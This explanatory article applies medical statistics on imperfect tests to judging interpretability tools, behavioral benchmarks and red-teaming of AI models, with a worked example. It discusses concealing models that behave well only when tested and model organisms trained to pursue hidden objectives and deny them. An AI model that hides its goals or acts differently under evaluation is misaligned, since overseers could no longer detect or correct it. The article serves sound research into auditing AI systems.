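# Estimating the accuracy of interpretability and behavioral tests of AI models when no model's true alignment is known

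## The problem of judging a test without knowing the truth

A diagnostic test sorts cases by whether they have some condition, and it makes both false positive and false negative errors. Researchers usually measure these errors by running the test on cases whose true status is already known, but that status is often unknown. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades and have two main methods. They can combine several imperfect tests by a fixed rule and treat the result as the truth, which is called a composite reference standard. Or they can use a latent class model, which treats the truth as unobserved and estimates every test's error rates from how the tests agree and disagree. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025), a simulation study, calls latent class models a common approach when no perfect test exists.

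Developers and auditors of AI models have a similar problem. They want to know whether a model is misaligned, meaning roughly that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. They can examine its internals, run standard tests on it or attack it, but nobody can directly measure how often each method errs on the models people actually use. Whether the medical methods could estimate these error rates depends partly on mathematics and partly on how AI models and their tests behave.

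### Accuracy and the reference standard

The target condition is the property a test should detect, such as tuberculosis in a child or misalignment in an audited model (the AI model under test). Prevalence is the share of cases that have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the test flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the test clears. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, use these terms this way for patients, and the same definitions apply to AI models.

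Youden's J puts the two kinds of accuracy into one number:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A test that flags 30% of all cases at random has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.70, so its J is zero and it carries no information. A perfect test has a J of one. J gives both kinds of error equal weight. An auditor may not want this, because releasing a misaligned AI model could do far more harm than re-examining a sound one.

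Someone with a single test result usually wants to know the chance that a flagged case really has the condition. That chance depends on prevalence. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, about 64% of flags are correct when prevalence is 20%, but only about 12% when prevalence is 2%. An auditor therefore needs to know the prevalence as well as the test's error rates to interpret its flags.

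To estimate any of these quantities, researchers normally compare the test with a reference standard, a test or procedure whose results they treat as the truth. If the standard makes no errors, they can estimate the quantities by counting. An error-free standard is often too expensive, too risky for the patient or unethical, and Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined reference standard. They also warn against treating one imperfect method, such as the senior clinician's opinion, as correct, because this biases the estimated error rates of everything compared with it.

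No perfect test exists for tuberculosis of the lungs in children. The best available reference is to grow the bacteria in culture from a sputum sample, which is known to miss cases. In *Diagnostic Test Accuracy in Childhood Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, Schumacher, van Smeden and colleagues (2016) studied 749 South African children in hospital with suspected disease. They used five tests, none of which they treated as the truth: culture, microscopy of a sputum smear, a molecular test called Xpert, a skin test and a chest X-ray. Using a latent class model, they estimated that 27% of the children had the disease (95% interval 21% to 35%) and that culture had a sensitivity of only 60% (46% to 76%).

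By this estimate, about 200 children had the disease, while culture was positive for 122. If the researchers had treated culture as the truth, they would have counted an X-ray that correctly flagged one of the missed children as a false alarm. The X-ray had an estimated sensitivity of 64% and specificity of 78%, compared with 75% and 69% for the skin test. Their J values were almost the same, 0.42 and 0.44, although the X-ray missed more sick children and the skin test raised more false alarms. The analysis relied partly on outside knowledge. The estimated specificities of the three laboratory tests were close to 100%, in line with prior information the researchers had supplied.

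### Three kinds of test for AI models

An interpretability tool takes as input the audited model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of activations, using weights that researchers derive from examples. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes ten linear probes. For each one, the researchers picked the layer that best separated held-out examples and fixed that choice before scoring the audited model. Other tools produce text. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another AI model's activations; natural-language autoencoders, which write a description of an activation; and sparse autoencoders, which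 break an activation into a few labelled features. To reach a verdict of "flagged" or "cleared", an auditor can average a probe's scores over a fixed set of prompts and compare the result with a chosen threshold, or have a judge read the descriptions and decide whether they point to misalignment.

The choice of signal matters as much as the threshold. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) distinguishes a probe's ability to detect harmful content in a prompt from its ability to predict the AI model's answer, and treats these as claims that need different evidence. On one Llama model, a probe predicted the model's behavior well, with an AUROC of 0.983 (the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one). So a probe can predict behavior, but a high score for detecting harmful prompts does not show that it does.

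A behavioral test uses only what the audited model writes or does in prepared situations. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 language models through eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items. They scored each answer as one or zero, using phrase matching, a trained classifier or another language model as judge. The share of ones is a model's pass rate, and an auditor can flag every model whose rate falls below a chosen threshold. The researchers also set a threshold to catch models that turn unusually cautious when they recognize a test. They computed how improbable each model's pattern of answers was and placed the threshold at the most improbable tenth of 171 models. They describe the resulting 10% false positive rate as a policy choice. The rate is 10% only if none of those 171 models was itself behaving differently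 under test, so even the threshold's false positive rate depends on the unknown truth about the models.

In a red-teaming exercise, people or another AI model try to make the audited model behave badly, adapting their attacks as the conversation goes on. This produces a set of transcripts, each with a judgment of how bad it is. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) describe an automated audit with much the same structure in *When No Benchmark Exists*, in which an auditor model probes the audited model over several turns and a judge model grades each scenario from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The overall score is the average grade rescaled to run from 0 to 100. If seven of eight scenarios earn a 4 and one earns a 0, the score is 87.5. A rule that flags any score under 80 would clear this model, but a rule that flags any severe failure would not. Gautam and colleagues report the rate of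 severe failures separately for this reason.

A sensitivity of 0.80 therefore applies only to a particular combination of prompts, attackers, judge and cutoff. Changing the judge alone creates a new test with its own error rates, and the sensitivity can change a great deal. In Gautam and colleagues' audits, the smallest judge model rated as minor or passing 44% of the failures that a much stronger AI model graded as serious.

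### Why the truth is missing

An autopsy can eventually show whether a patient had certain diseases, but no comparable check exists for whether a deployed AI model is aligned. A model that behaves well under test may be aligned, or it may be a concealing model, one that is misaligned but behaves well when observed or tested. Bad behavior is harder to interpret than one might expect.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that can be labeled with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, so labeling a behavior this way requires a claim about beliefs and goals. A dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens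 the door. Similarly, an AI model that gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may have learned only to respond to the name that way, without aiming to cause a false belief.

Fictional scenarios cause a further problem. One benchmark casts the AI model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President, and scores a denial as dishonest. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and gaze. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed the situation was real. They accept that written reasoning can settle some cases, where a model states an intention to deceive. But if labels rest on written reasoning, any deception the model doesn't write out is labeled honest, which is the error a detector for hidden misalignment should avoid.

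Researchers get round this problem by training an AI model to have a known hidden flaw. Such a model is called a planted-misalignment model, or model organism. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the AI graders that score answers during training, have 52 biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. The team had invented all of them. It trained Claude to exploit 47 of the biases and never to admit why. Claude also exploited the other five, which made the team confident that it had planted a general objective rather than separate habits. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which did not, was the only one without access to the training data.

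Those audits could be graded only because the first team knew what it had planted. In a larger collection of models with planted flaws, such as the 56 released with *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the share that a test flags is its sensitivity to planted flaws. Unmodified models can serve as negative cases for estimating specificity, if they really are sound.

Such figures may not carry over well to misalignment that arises by itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 AI models, each with one of three quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods, tuned so that each quirk showed up about equally often under every method. Even so, the success of four interpretability tools varied widely with the training method. When the researchers worked the quirk into the preference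 training that the AI model would normally get, the tools often did worse than on standard planted models. They generally did far worse on AI models that had picked up the quirk by imitating another AI model's answers. A tool's sensitivity to planted flaws thus depends partly on how they were planted. Because these AI models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were harmless, the results do not show how hard a serious natural case would be to detect.

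Karvonen and colleagues studied behavior that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters. They then asked another AI model to predict which edits to a prompt would change the behavior, with and without access to interpretability tools. None of the three tools improved the predictions, although tools of the same kinds had helped in audits of models with planted misalignment. Their explanation is that narrow training leaves content in the activations that stands out as out of place, whereas the cause of a natural behavior is usually some feature of the prompt. This evidence is indirect, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from detecting misalignment.

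Smith and colleagues add that a model with planted misalignment may be acting on reflex rather than strategy, and that the better it hides the flaw, the harder it is to confirm that the planting worked. Better training may not remove this difficulty. All this suggests that an auditor who relies on results from planted flaws is more likely to overrate an interpretability tool than to underrate it, though it doesn't prove that those results fail to carry over to flaws that weren't planted.

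### Comparing different methods on the same AI model

If no single test can stand in for the truth, several different ones might check each other. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes a field split between people who study behavior and people who study internal representations, with little contact between them. Drawing on immunology and cybersecurity, it calls for "strategic diversity", the use of methods that work in unrelated ways, so that one may catch a misalignment that another misses. A 2026 proposal comes closer to measurement. It involves running behavioral tests, interpretability tools and red-teaming on the same AI model, measuring how often they agree, and treating disagreement as a sign of where the model's apparent alignment differs from its actual alignment. Neither proposal converts agreement into error rates, and agreement alone is not enough to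 do so, because two tests can agree when both are wrong.

A latent class model is one way to take that further step, but as of early December 2026 no published study appears to fit one to interpretability and behavioral results together. The closest work is by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose statistical model gives each AI model a position θ on a continuous scale and each test item a difficulty b and a sharpness a. The probability of a safe answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Like a latent class model, it infers unobserved quantities from patterns of results. But it has no class of misaligned AI models, so it doesn't give a sensitivity or specificity for detecting them, and all eight of its benchmarks are behavioral.

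Gautam and colleagues also work without labels but use a different method. They check that their audit separates ordinary AI models from copies with the refusal behavior removed (AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00), that scores depend more on the audited model than on the auditor or the judge, and that scores stabilize over ten reruns. They state that these checks do not show that the score reflects real-world safety. An audit could pass all three and still have an unknown sensitivity to hidden misalignment.

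### A running example

The example below, including its error rates, is invented. An auditor applies three tests to 10,000 models, 2,000 (20%) of which are misaligned. The number of models is large enough to ignore chance variation.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Audited models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2,200 |
| Behavioral test | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1,600 |
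| Red-teaming | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 2,800 |

The tests' errors are independent in that, among audited models of the same true status, one test's result does not help predict another's. Each count can therefore be calculated by multiplication. All three tests flag 2,000 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 672 misaligned models and 8,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 6 aligned ones, for a total of 678. The patterns below list the results of the interpretability tool, behavioral test, and red-teaming in that order, with 1 for flagged and 0 for cleared.

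| Pattern | Misaligned (hidden) | Aligned (hidden) | Total (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 672 | 6 | 678 |
| 110 | 168 | 34 | 202 |
| 101 | 448 | 114 | 562 |
| 100 | 112 | 646 | 758 |
| 011 | 288 | 54 | 342 |
| 010 | 72 | 306 | 378 |
| 001 | 192 | 1,026 | 1,218 |
| 000 | 48 | 5,814 | 5,862 |

The analyst sees only the eight totals in the last column. The prevalence, the error rates and the two middle columns are all unknown.

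The analyst could use red-teaming, the test with the highest J, as the reference standard for the interpretability tool. Red-teaming flags 2,800 audited models, and the interpretability tool flags 1,240 of those, so its sensitivity appears to be 44%. The tool clears 6,240 of the 7,200 models that red-teaming clears, for an apparent specificity of 87%. The apparent sensitivity is so low because 1,200 of the red-teaming flags are false alarms, and each one that the interpretability tool correctly clears counts as a miss. If the analyst uses the behavioral test as the reference instead, the same tool appears to have a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 84%, compared with true values of 70% and 90%.

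## Composite reference standards: combining tests by a fixed rule

The interpretability tool in the running example looks much worse than it is when scored against red-teaming alone or the behavioral test alone. An obvious remedy is to combine these two component tests into a composite reference standard. Several groups had already used composites for infections when Alonzo and Pepe (1998) set out the general method in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*.

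### From component tests to a verdict

The researchers choose the component tests and fix a rule for combining them. Under an "any positive" rule, a case counts as having the target condition if at least one component flags it. Under an "all positive" rule, every component must flag it. With three or more components, the rule can instead require a certain number of flags, such as two out of four. The researchers then classify every case by the rule and compare the new test's results with those classifications. The new test's apparent sensitivity is the share of composite-positive cases that it flags, and its apparent specificity is the share of composite-negative cases that it clears.

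Alonzo and Pepe illustrate this with 324 specimens tested for chlamydia. The new test was an enzyme immunoassay, and the components were cell culture and PCR, which amplifies the bacterium's DNA. Culture was positive for 23 specimens, of which the new test flagged 20, for an apparent sensitivity of 87%. PCR then found the bacterium in 6 of the 301 culture-negative specimens. The "any positive" rule therefore counted 29 specimens as infected, of which the new test flagged 24, or 83%. The new test's apparent specificity rose from 97.7% to 99.0%, because PCR found the bacterium in four of the seven specimens previously counted as false positives.

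The composite must not include the test being evaluated. MacLean, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, re-analyzed a study of the molecular test Xpert in which Xpert's result was one of the composite's four components. For tuberculous meningitis, Xpert's apparent sensitivity was 33%, 50%, 70% or 100%, depending on whether the rule required one, two, three or four positive results, while the latent class estimate was 53%. The 100% was guaranteed, because no patient could meet the strictest rule without a positive Xpert result.

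The new test can also influence the reference less obviously, through discrepant analysis, in which researchers apply a further test only to the cases where the new test and the first reference disagree. This saves work, but *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) strongly discourages it because re-examining disagreements can only increase agreement. On the chlamydia data it gives a sensitivity of 92%, compared with 83% for the composite. An auditor could easily make the same mistake by doing further tests only on the AI models where an interpretability tool and red-teaming disagree. In the running example, if the behavioral test settles those disagreements, the tool's sensitivity of 0.70 appears to be 0.81.

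### How the composite's errors affect the new test

Suppose two component tests have sensitivities Se₁ and Se₂ and specificities Sp₁ and Sp₂. If their errors are independent, the composite has the following accuracy:

| Rule | Composite's sensitivity | Composite's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) | Sp₁ × Sp₂ |
| All positive | Se₁ × Se₂ | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) |

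An "any positive" composite misses a case only when both components miss it, but it repeats every false alarm that either one raises. An "all positive" composite does the reverse, raising a false alarm only when both components do but repeating every miss by either one.

The next table applies these formulas to the running example and shows how the interpretability tool would score against each reference. The tool's true sensitivity is 0.70 and its true specificity is 0.90.

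| Reference standard | Reference's sensitivity | Reference's specificity | Tool's apparent sensitivity | Tool's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral test alone | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Red-teaming alone | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Either one positive | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Both positive | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The "any positive" composite labels 3,380 audited models as misaligned, and the tool flags 1,442 of them. The "all positive" composite labels 1,020 as misaligned, and the tool flags 678 of those.

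Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive exact expressions for these distortions. Let w be the share of composite-positive cases that are really free of the condition, and v the share of composite-negative cases that really have it. If the new test's errors are independent of the composite's, their results amount to:

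apparent sensitivity = true sensitivity − w × J

apparent specificity = true specificity − v × J

This happens because the composite-positive group contains both misaligned and aligned models. The tool flags the misaligned ones at its sensitivity and the aligned ones only at its false positive rate, and the difference between those rates is J. Under "any positive", 1,540 of the 3,380 composite positives are aligned, so the aligned share w is 0.46 and the tool's measured sensitivity falls by 0.27. Under "all positive", w is only 0.06, but 1,040 of the 8,980 composite negatives are misaligned, which lowers the measured specificity by 0.07.

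Because J multiplies both errors, a better tool loses more sensitivity and specificity when scored against the composite. A perfect interpretability tool, with a J of one, would appear to have a sensitivity of only 0.54 against the "any positive" composite. Comparing tools on apparent sensitivity can also rank them in the wrong order. A tool with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.70 is worse on both counts than the one in the example, but its apparent sensitivity would be higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.43, because its many false alarms often coincide with the composite's. Ranking tools by apparent J gives the correct order, provided that each tool's errors are independent of the composite's. By the formulas, apparent J is the true J multiplied by 1 − w − v, and that factor is the same for every tool scored against the same composite on the same audited models.

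### The case for a fixed rule

The main attraction of a composite is that anyone can see how each verdict was reached and reproduce it. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend specifying the rule before the study begins, so that the researchers can't adjust it to suit the results. Alonzo and Pepe prefer composites to latent class models because a composite defines infection by results that everyone can observe. A latent class model instead defines infection as whatever unobserved status links the test results, and it relies on assumptions that researchers cannot fully check.

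A shared rule might also make studies comparable. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, reviewed 139 papers containing 413 comparisons of one typhoid test with another. Sixty of the comparisons used a composite, but the components and cutoffs varied between studies. Storey and colleagues argue that typhoid researchers should agree on a standard composite. Evaluations of AI models have a similar problem, because changing the judge or threshold creates a different test.

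Choosing the rule still requires judgment, as Naaktgeboren and colleagues acknowledge. In their example of 100 patients, based on a study of trichomoniasis, the same new test has a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.98 under "any positive", but 0.96 and 0.80 under "all positive". When the best choice is uncertain, they suggest repeating the analysis with other rules, which shows how much the estimates depend on the rule but not which rule is right.

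### More tests and different prevalence

*Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) shows that each test added to an "any positive" composite raises its sensitivity but, unless every component has perfect specificity, lowers its specificity. The composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect reference only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of those of the test being evaluated.

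Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, make the same criticism. Their example is a composite that counts a child as having tuberculosis if culture, smear microscopy, a chest X-ray or a skin test is positive. This finds more cases than culture alone. But Schumacher and colleagues estimated the specificity of the X-ray at 78% and of the skin test at 69%. If their errors are independent, at least one will be positive in about 46% of children who do not have tuberculosis.

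The same thing happens in the running example if the auditor adds a second red-teaming exercise, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, to the "any positive" composite. The composite's sensitivity rises from 0.92 to 0.98, but its specificity falls from 0.81 to 0.69. The interpretability tool's apparent sensitivity then drops from 0.43 to 0.36, further from its true value than with either reference alone.

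Prevalence affects the results even if the tests stay the same. If 5% of the audited models are misaligned instead of 20%, false alarms make up a larger share of the composite positives, and the tool's apparent sensitivity under "any positive" falls to 0.22. If half are misaligned, it is 0.60. The tool's true sensitivity is 0.70 in every case. Dendukuri and colleagues conclude that composites cannot standardize results across settings where prevalence differs, which undercuts Storey and colleagues' hope for comparable studies. Two AI developers could apply the same composite to the same tool and publish very different figures because one trains misaligned models more often.

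Dendukuri and colleagues trace these problems to the fact that a composite discards uncertainty. In the running example, 94% of the audited models that both behavioral methods flag are misaligned, compared with 36% of those that only red-teaming flags. The "any positive" rule treats both groups as certainly misaligned, whereas a latent class model would give each pattern of results its own probability of misalignment. *Diagnostic research in the absence of a gold standard* (2016), a doctoral thesis on both approaches, finds large biases from composites but advises caution with latent class models too.

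### Penalizing a tool for finding hidden misalignment

An auditor may want an interpretability tool because it could reveal misalignment that behavior does not. A composite built from behavioral evidence counts such a discovery as a false alarm. Under the "all positive" rule, the tool in the running example appears to raise 1,522 false alarms, but 728 of those models, almost half, are misaligned. Under the "any positive" rule, it appears to raise 758, and 112 of those models are misaligned.

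These figures are mild because the example assumes that the behavioral test and red-teaming miss misaligned models at random. They would miss concealing models systematically, because those models behave well whenever someone tests them. If a tool flagged every concealing model and nothing else, and neither behavioral method flagged any of them, the tool's apparent sensitivity against either composite would be zero, and every correct detection would count as a false alarm. An auditor who used the composite to choose between tools, or to set a tool's threshold, would favor tools that repeat the results of the behavioral methods.

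### When the tool and the composite err together

Shared errors raise the estimates instead, because the new test agrees with the composite more often when it tends to miss the same cases and raise the same false alarms. Storey and colleagues constructed an example in which a typhoid test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. Against a composite of fever and two other tests, its estimated sensitivity is 52.5% and its estimated specificity is 85.2% if all errors are independent. If its results correlate at 0.7 with those of one component among patients of the same true status, the estimates become 75.4% and 92.6%. The specificity estimate is then too high, while the sensitivity estimate is still slightly too low because two opposite biases nearly cancel.

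In the running example, the tool's apparent sensitivity can also be too high. Suppose the interpretability tool tends to catch the same misaligned models as the behavioral test, perhaps because its developers trained it on transcripts from similar tests. Of the 1,200 misaligned models that the behavioral test flags, the tool now flags 1,080 instead of 840. It flags only 320 of the other 800, so its overall sensitivity is still 0.70. Red-teaming remains independent of both, and all errors on aligned models remain independent. Under "all positive", the tool then flags 870 of the 1,020 composite positives, so its apparent sensitivity is 0.85.

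Subtil and colleagues give the general expression. If the tool's errors are linked only to those of the first component, its apparent sensitivity under "all positive" rises by

[p × Se₂ × c₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₂) × c₀] ÷ P

where p is the prevalence, P is the share of all cases that the composite labels positive, and c₁ and c₀ are the covariances between the two tests' results among cases with and without the condition. Here c₁ is 0.12 and c₀ is zero, which gives an increase of 0.19. Under "any positive" the same dependence adds only about 0.01. Red-teaming already makes 80% of the misaligned models composite-positive, whatever the behavioral test finds, so the link between the tool and the behavioral test matters only for the other 20%.

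If all errors were independent, the apparent sensitivity would be a lower bound on the true sensitivity. When tests may share errors, the apparent sensitivity could be too high or too low, and which bias is larger can't be determined from the composite's results alone.

Dependence among the components also weakens a composite. Naaktgeboren and colleagues point out that using several tests helps only if they catch each other's mistakes. If red-teaming flags exactly the misaligned models that the behavioral test flags, adding it does not raise the composite's sensitivity. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend choosing tests that measure different biological aspects of a disease, and keeping the people who interpret one test unaware of the other results. Someone auditing an AI model could likewise keep the red team from seeing the behavioral scores.

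### When a composite is defensible

A composite is well justified when its rule defines the target condition. Clinicians already diagnose rheumatic fever and depression by explicit rules that combine several findings. Naaktgeboren and colleagues write that where no one can define the true disease status, the composite should reflect a "provisional working definition". An AI developer might similarly refuse to release any model that fails either the behavioral test or red-teaming. If the target condition is "would fail the release tests", the "any positive" composite makes no errors, and 0.43 is the interpretability tool's true sensitivity. That figure would be useful if the tool cost less to run than the full tests and could screen models before them, but it would not measure how well the tool detects misalignment.

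Dendukuri and colleagues warn against using a clinical decision rule as a research standard without considering how the two differ. A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient, so a yes-or-no rule is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Researchers estimating a test's accuracy do not have to classify each patient as having the condition or not. Similarly, a developer needs a rule for deciding which AI models to release, but does not have to treat the rule's results as the truth when evaluating its tools.

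The "any positive" rule also works well when false alarms are almost impossible. Storey and colleagues treat blood culture for typhoid as perfectly specific, although it misses about half of cases. If every component is perfectly specific and the components' errors are independent of the new test's, w is zero and the new test's apparent sensitivity is correct, however many cases the composite misses, but its apparent specificity is too low. Red-teaming could come close to this standard for a narrow target, such as whether an AI model can be induced to give instructions for a particular weapon, because experts can check the transcript. It probably can't do so for misalignment, since even clearly bad behavior may have another explanation.

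Naaktgeboren and colleagues ask researchers to publish the new test's results for every combination of component results, whichever rule the researchers choose. For three tests on AI models, this means publishing the eight pattern totals in the running example. Another analyst can then apply a different rule or fit a latent class model to the same data.

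## How a latent class model infers error rates from agreement

The eight pattern totals in the running example are enough to recover the prevalence and every test's error rates exactly, provided that the tests err independently among audited models of the same true status. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains that results alone carry some information about accuracy, because if two AI judges disagree about which tasks another AI model completed correctly, at least one of them must be wrong. A latent class model can also estimate how often each test errs, by assuming that tests agree more often than chance only because they all respond to the same hidden status.

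### The statistical model and its likelihood

The latent class model divides audited models into two classes, misaligned and aligned. With three tests, it has seven unknowns: the prevalence p, and a sensitivity (Se) and false positive rate (FP) for each test. Subscript 1 refers to the interpretability tool, 2 to the behavioral test and 3 to red-teaming.

Both misaligned and aligned audited models can produce any given pattern of results, so the probability of a pattern is the sum of two terms. For pattern 101, in which the interpretability tool and red-teaming flag an audited model and the behavioral test clears it, the probability is

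P(101) = p × Se₁ × (1 − Se₂) × Se₃ + (1 − p) × FP₁ × (1 − FP₂) × FP₃

Conditional independence lets us multiply the probabilities within each term. With the true values from the running example, the terms are 0.0448 and 0.0114, which add up to 0.0562. This matches the 562 out of 10,000 audited models with this pattern. The other seven patterns have equations of the same form.

The analyst has to work backwards from the pattern totals to the seven unknowns. The usual method is maximum likelihood. The likelihood L is the probability of the whole set of results, given some choice of values for the unknowns. If n(111) is the number of audited models with pattern 111, and so on, then

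log L = n(111) × log P(111) + n(110) × log P(110) + … + n(000) × log P(000)

The maximum likelihood estimates are the values that maximize this sum. The sum is largest when each pattern's probability equals its observed share of the audited models, so any values that reproduce all eight shares exactly are maximum likelihood estimates.

### Why two tests are not enough

The shares of the patterns must add up to 100%, so one of them always follows from the rest. Three tests produce eight patterns and so seven free proportions, the same as the number of unknowns. Walter and Irwig give the counts for other numbers of tests:

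| Number of tests | Unknowns | Free proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Suppose the auditor in the running example had skipped red-teaming. The interpretability tool and the behavioral test both flag 880 audited models, the tool alone flags 1,320, the behavioral test alone flags 720, and neither flags 7,080. All three rows below reproduce these four totals, apart from rounding:

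| Prevalence | Tool's sensitivity | Tool's specificity | Behavioral test's sensitivity | Behavioral test's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 20% (true) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Running the same two tests on more models, however many, would not help the analyst choose between these rows. The analyst needs information from elsewhere. Walter and Irwig describe analyses in which researchers treat one test's error rates as known, or assume that neither test raises false alarms. A second group of cases with a different prevalence can also supply the missing information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) had only two AI models to label 35,361 code comments, and anchored its estimates with comments that people had labeled.

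A third test adds four free proportions but only two unknowns, so the number of proportions now equals the number of unknowns. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* calls the corresponding requirement for repeated use of a single test a "Rule of Three". Matching the counts is necessary but does not guarantee a solution. All three tests must also carry some information. If red-teaming flagged audited models at random, its results would be unrelated to those of the other tests, and the analyst would be no better off than with two.

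With four tests, the analyst can use the six leftover free proportions to check whether the latent class model fits. Walter and Irwig warn that this check may miss real violations of the model's assumptions, and that a poor fit can have causes other than shared errors. With three tests, no free proportions are left over, so an exact fit is not evidence that the assumptions are right.

### Solving the running example by hand

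Researchers normally leave the maximization to software. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, objected that this makes the method a black box, even to trained statisticians. For three tests, they derived formulas that a reader can work through with a calculator and later published them in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007). The formulas use only how often each test flags a case, how often each pair of tests flags the same case, and how often all three do.

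The derivation is short if one measures each result as a deviation from the test's overall flag rate. The interpretability tool flags misaligned audited models at a rate (1 − p) × J₁ above its overall rate, and aligned ones at a rate p × J₁ below it. The same formulas apply to the other tests, each with its own value of J.

The covariance between two tests is the average product of their deviations. If the tests err independently, that product averages (1 − p)² × J₁ × J₂ among misaligned audited models and p² × J₁ × J₂ among aligned ones. The overall average weights the first value by p and the second by 1 − p, and simplifies to p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂. Let v now stand for p × (1 − p). Then

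covariance of tests 1 and 2 = v × J₁ × J₂

The third central moment is the average product of all three deviations. Aligned audited models contribute a negative amount to it, because all three of their average deviations are negative. The result is

third central moment = v × (1 − 2p) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃

The analyst can calculate the left-hand sides from the pattern totals. The overall flag rates are 0.22 for the interpretability tool, 0.16 for the behavioral test and 0.28 for red-teaming. The tool and the behavioral test both flag the same 8.8% of audited models. If the two were independent, this overlap would be 0.22 × 0.16 = 3.52%. Their covariance is the difference, 0.0528. The covariance is 0.0624 for the tool and red-teaming, and 0.0572 for the behavioral test and red-teaming.

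For the third central moment, write f₁ for the first test's flag rate, f₁₂ for the share of audited models that tests 1 and 2 both flag, and so on:

f₁₂₃ − f₁₂f₃ − f₁₃f₂ − f₂₃f₁ + 2f₁f₂f₃ = 0.0678 − 0.02464 − 0.01984 − 0.02244 + 0.019712 = 0.020592

The next step is to square this moment and divide by the product of the three covariances. Every J cancels, which leaves (1 − 2p)² ÷ v. Since (1 − 2p)² is the same as 1 − 4v, this equals 1/v − 4. In the example the ratio is 2.25, so

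v = 1 ÷ (2.25 + 4) = 0.16

A prevalence of 0.20 gives this value of v, because 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. (So does 0.80, which the next subsection takes up.) The tool's accuracy then follows from the covariances:

J₁² = (0.0528 × 0.0624) ÷ (0.16 × 0.0572) = 0.36

J₁ is therefore 0.60. The tool's sensitivity is its overall flag rate plus (1 − p) × J₁, or 0.22 + 0.48 = 0.70. Its false positive rate is the flag rate minus p × J₁, or 0.22 − 0.12 = 0.10. The same steps give a J of 0.55 for the behavioral test and 0.65 for red-teaming, and then their error rates. All seven values match those used to construct the example.

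By these formulas, a test is accurate if it covaries strongly with the other two, relative to how strongly those two covary with each other. An uninformative test has no covariance with the others, so its estimated sensitivity and false positive rate both equal its flag rate. Pepe and Janes found this intuitive but wrote that they had no similar explanation for the prevalence formula. One explanation is that the third central moment measures how unequal the two classes are in size. If misaligned audited models are rare, a small group scores far above average on all three tests and a large group scores slightly below, which makes the moment positive. If the classes are the same size, the two groups' contributions cancel and the moment is zero.

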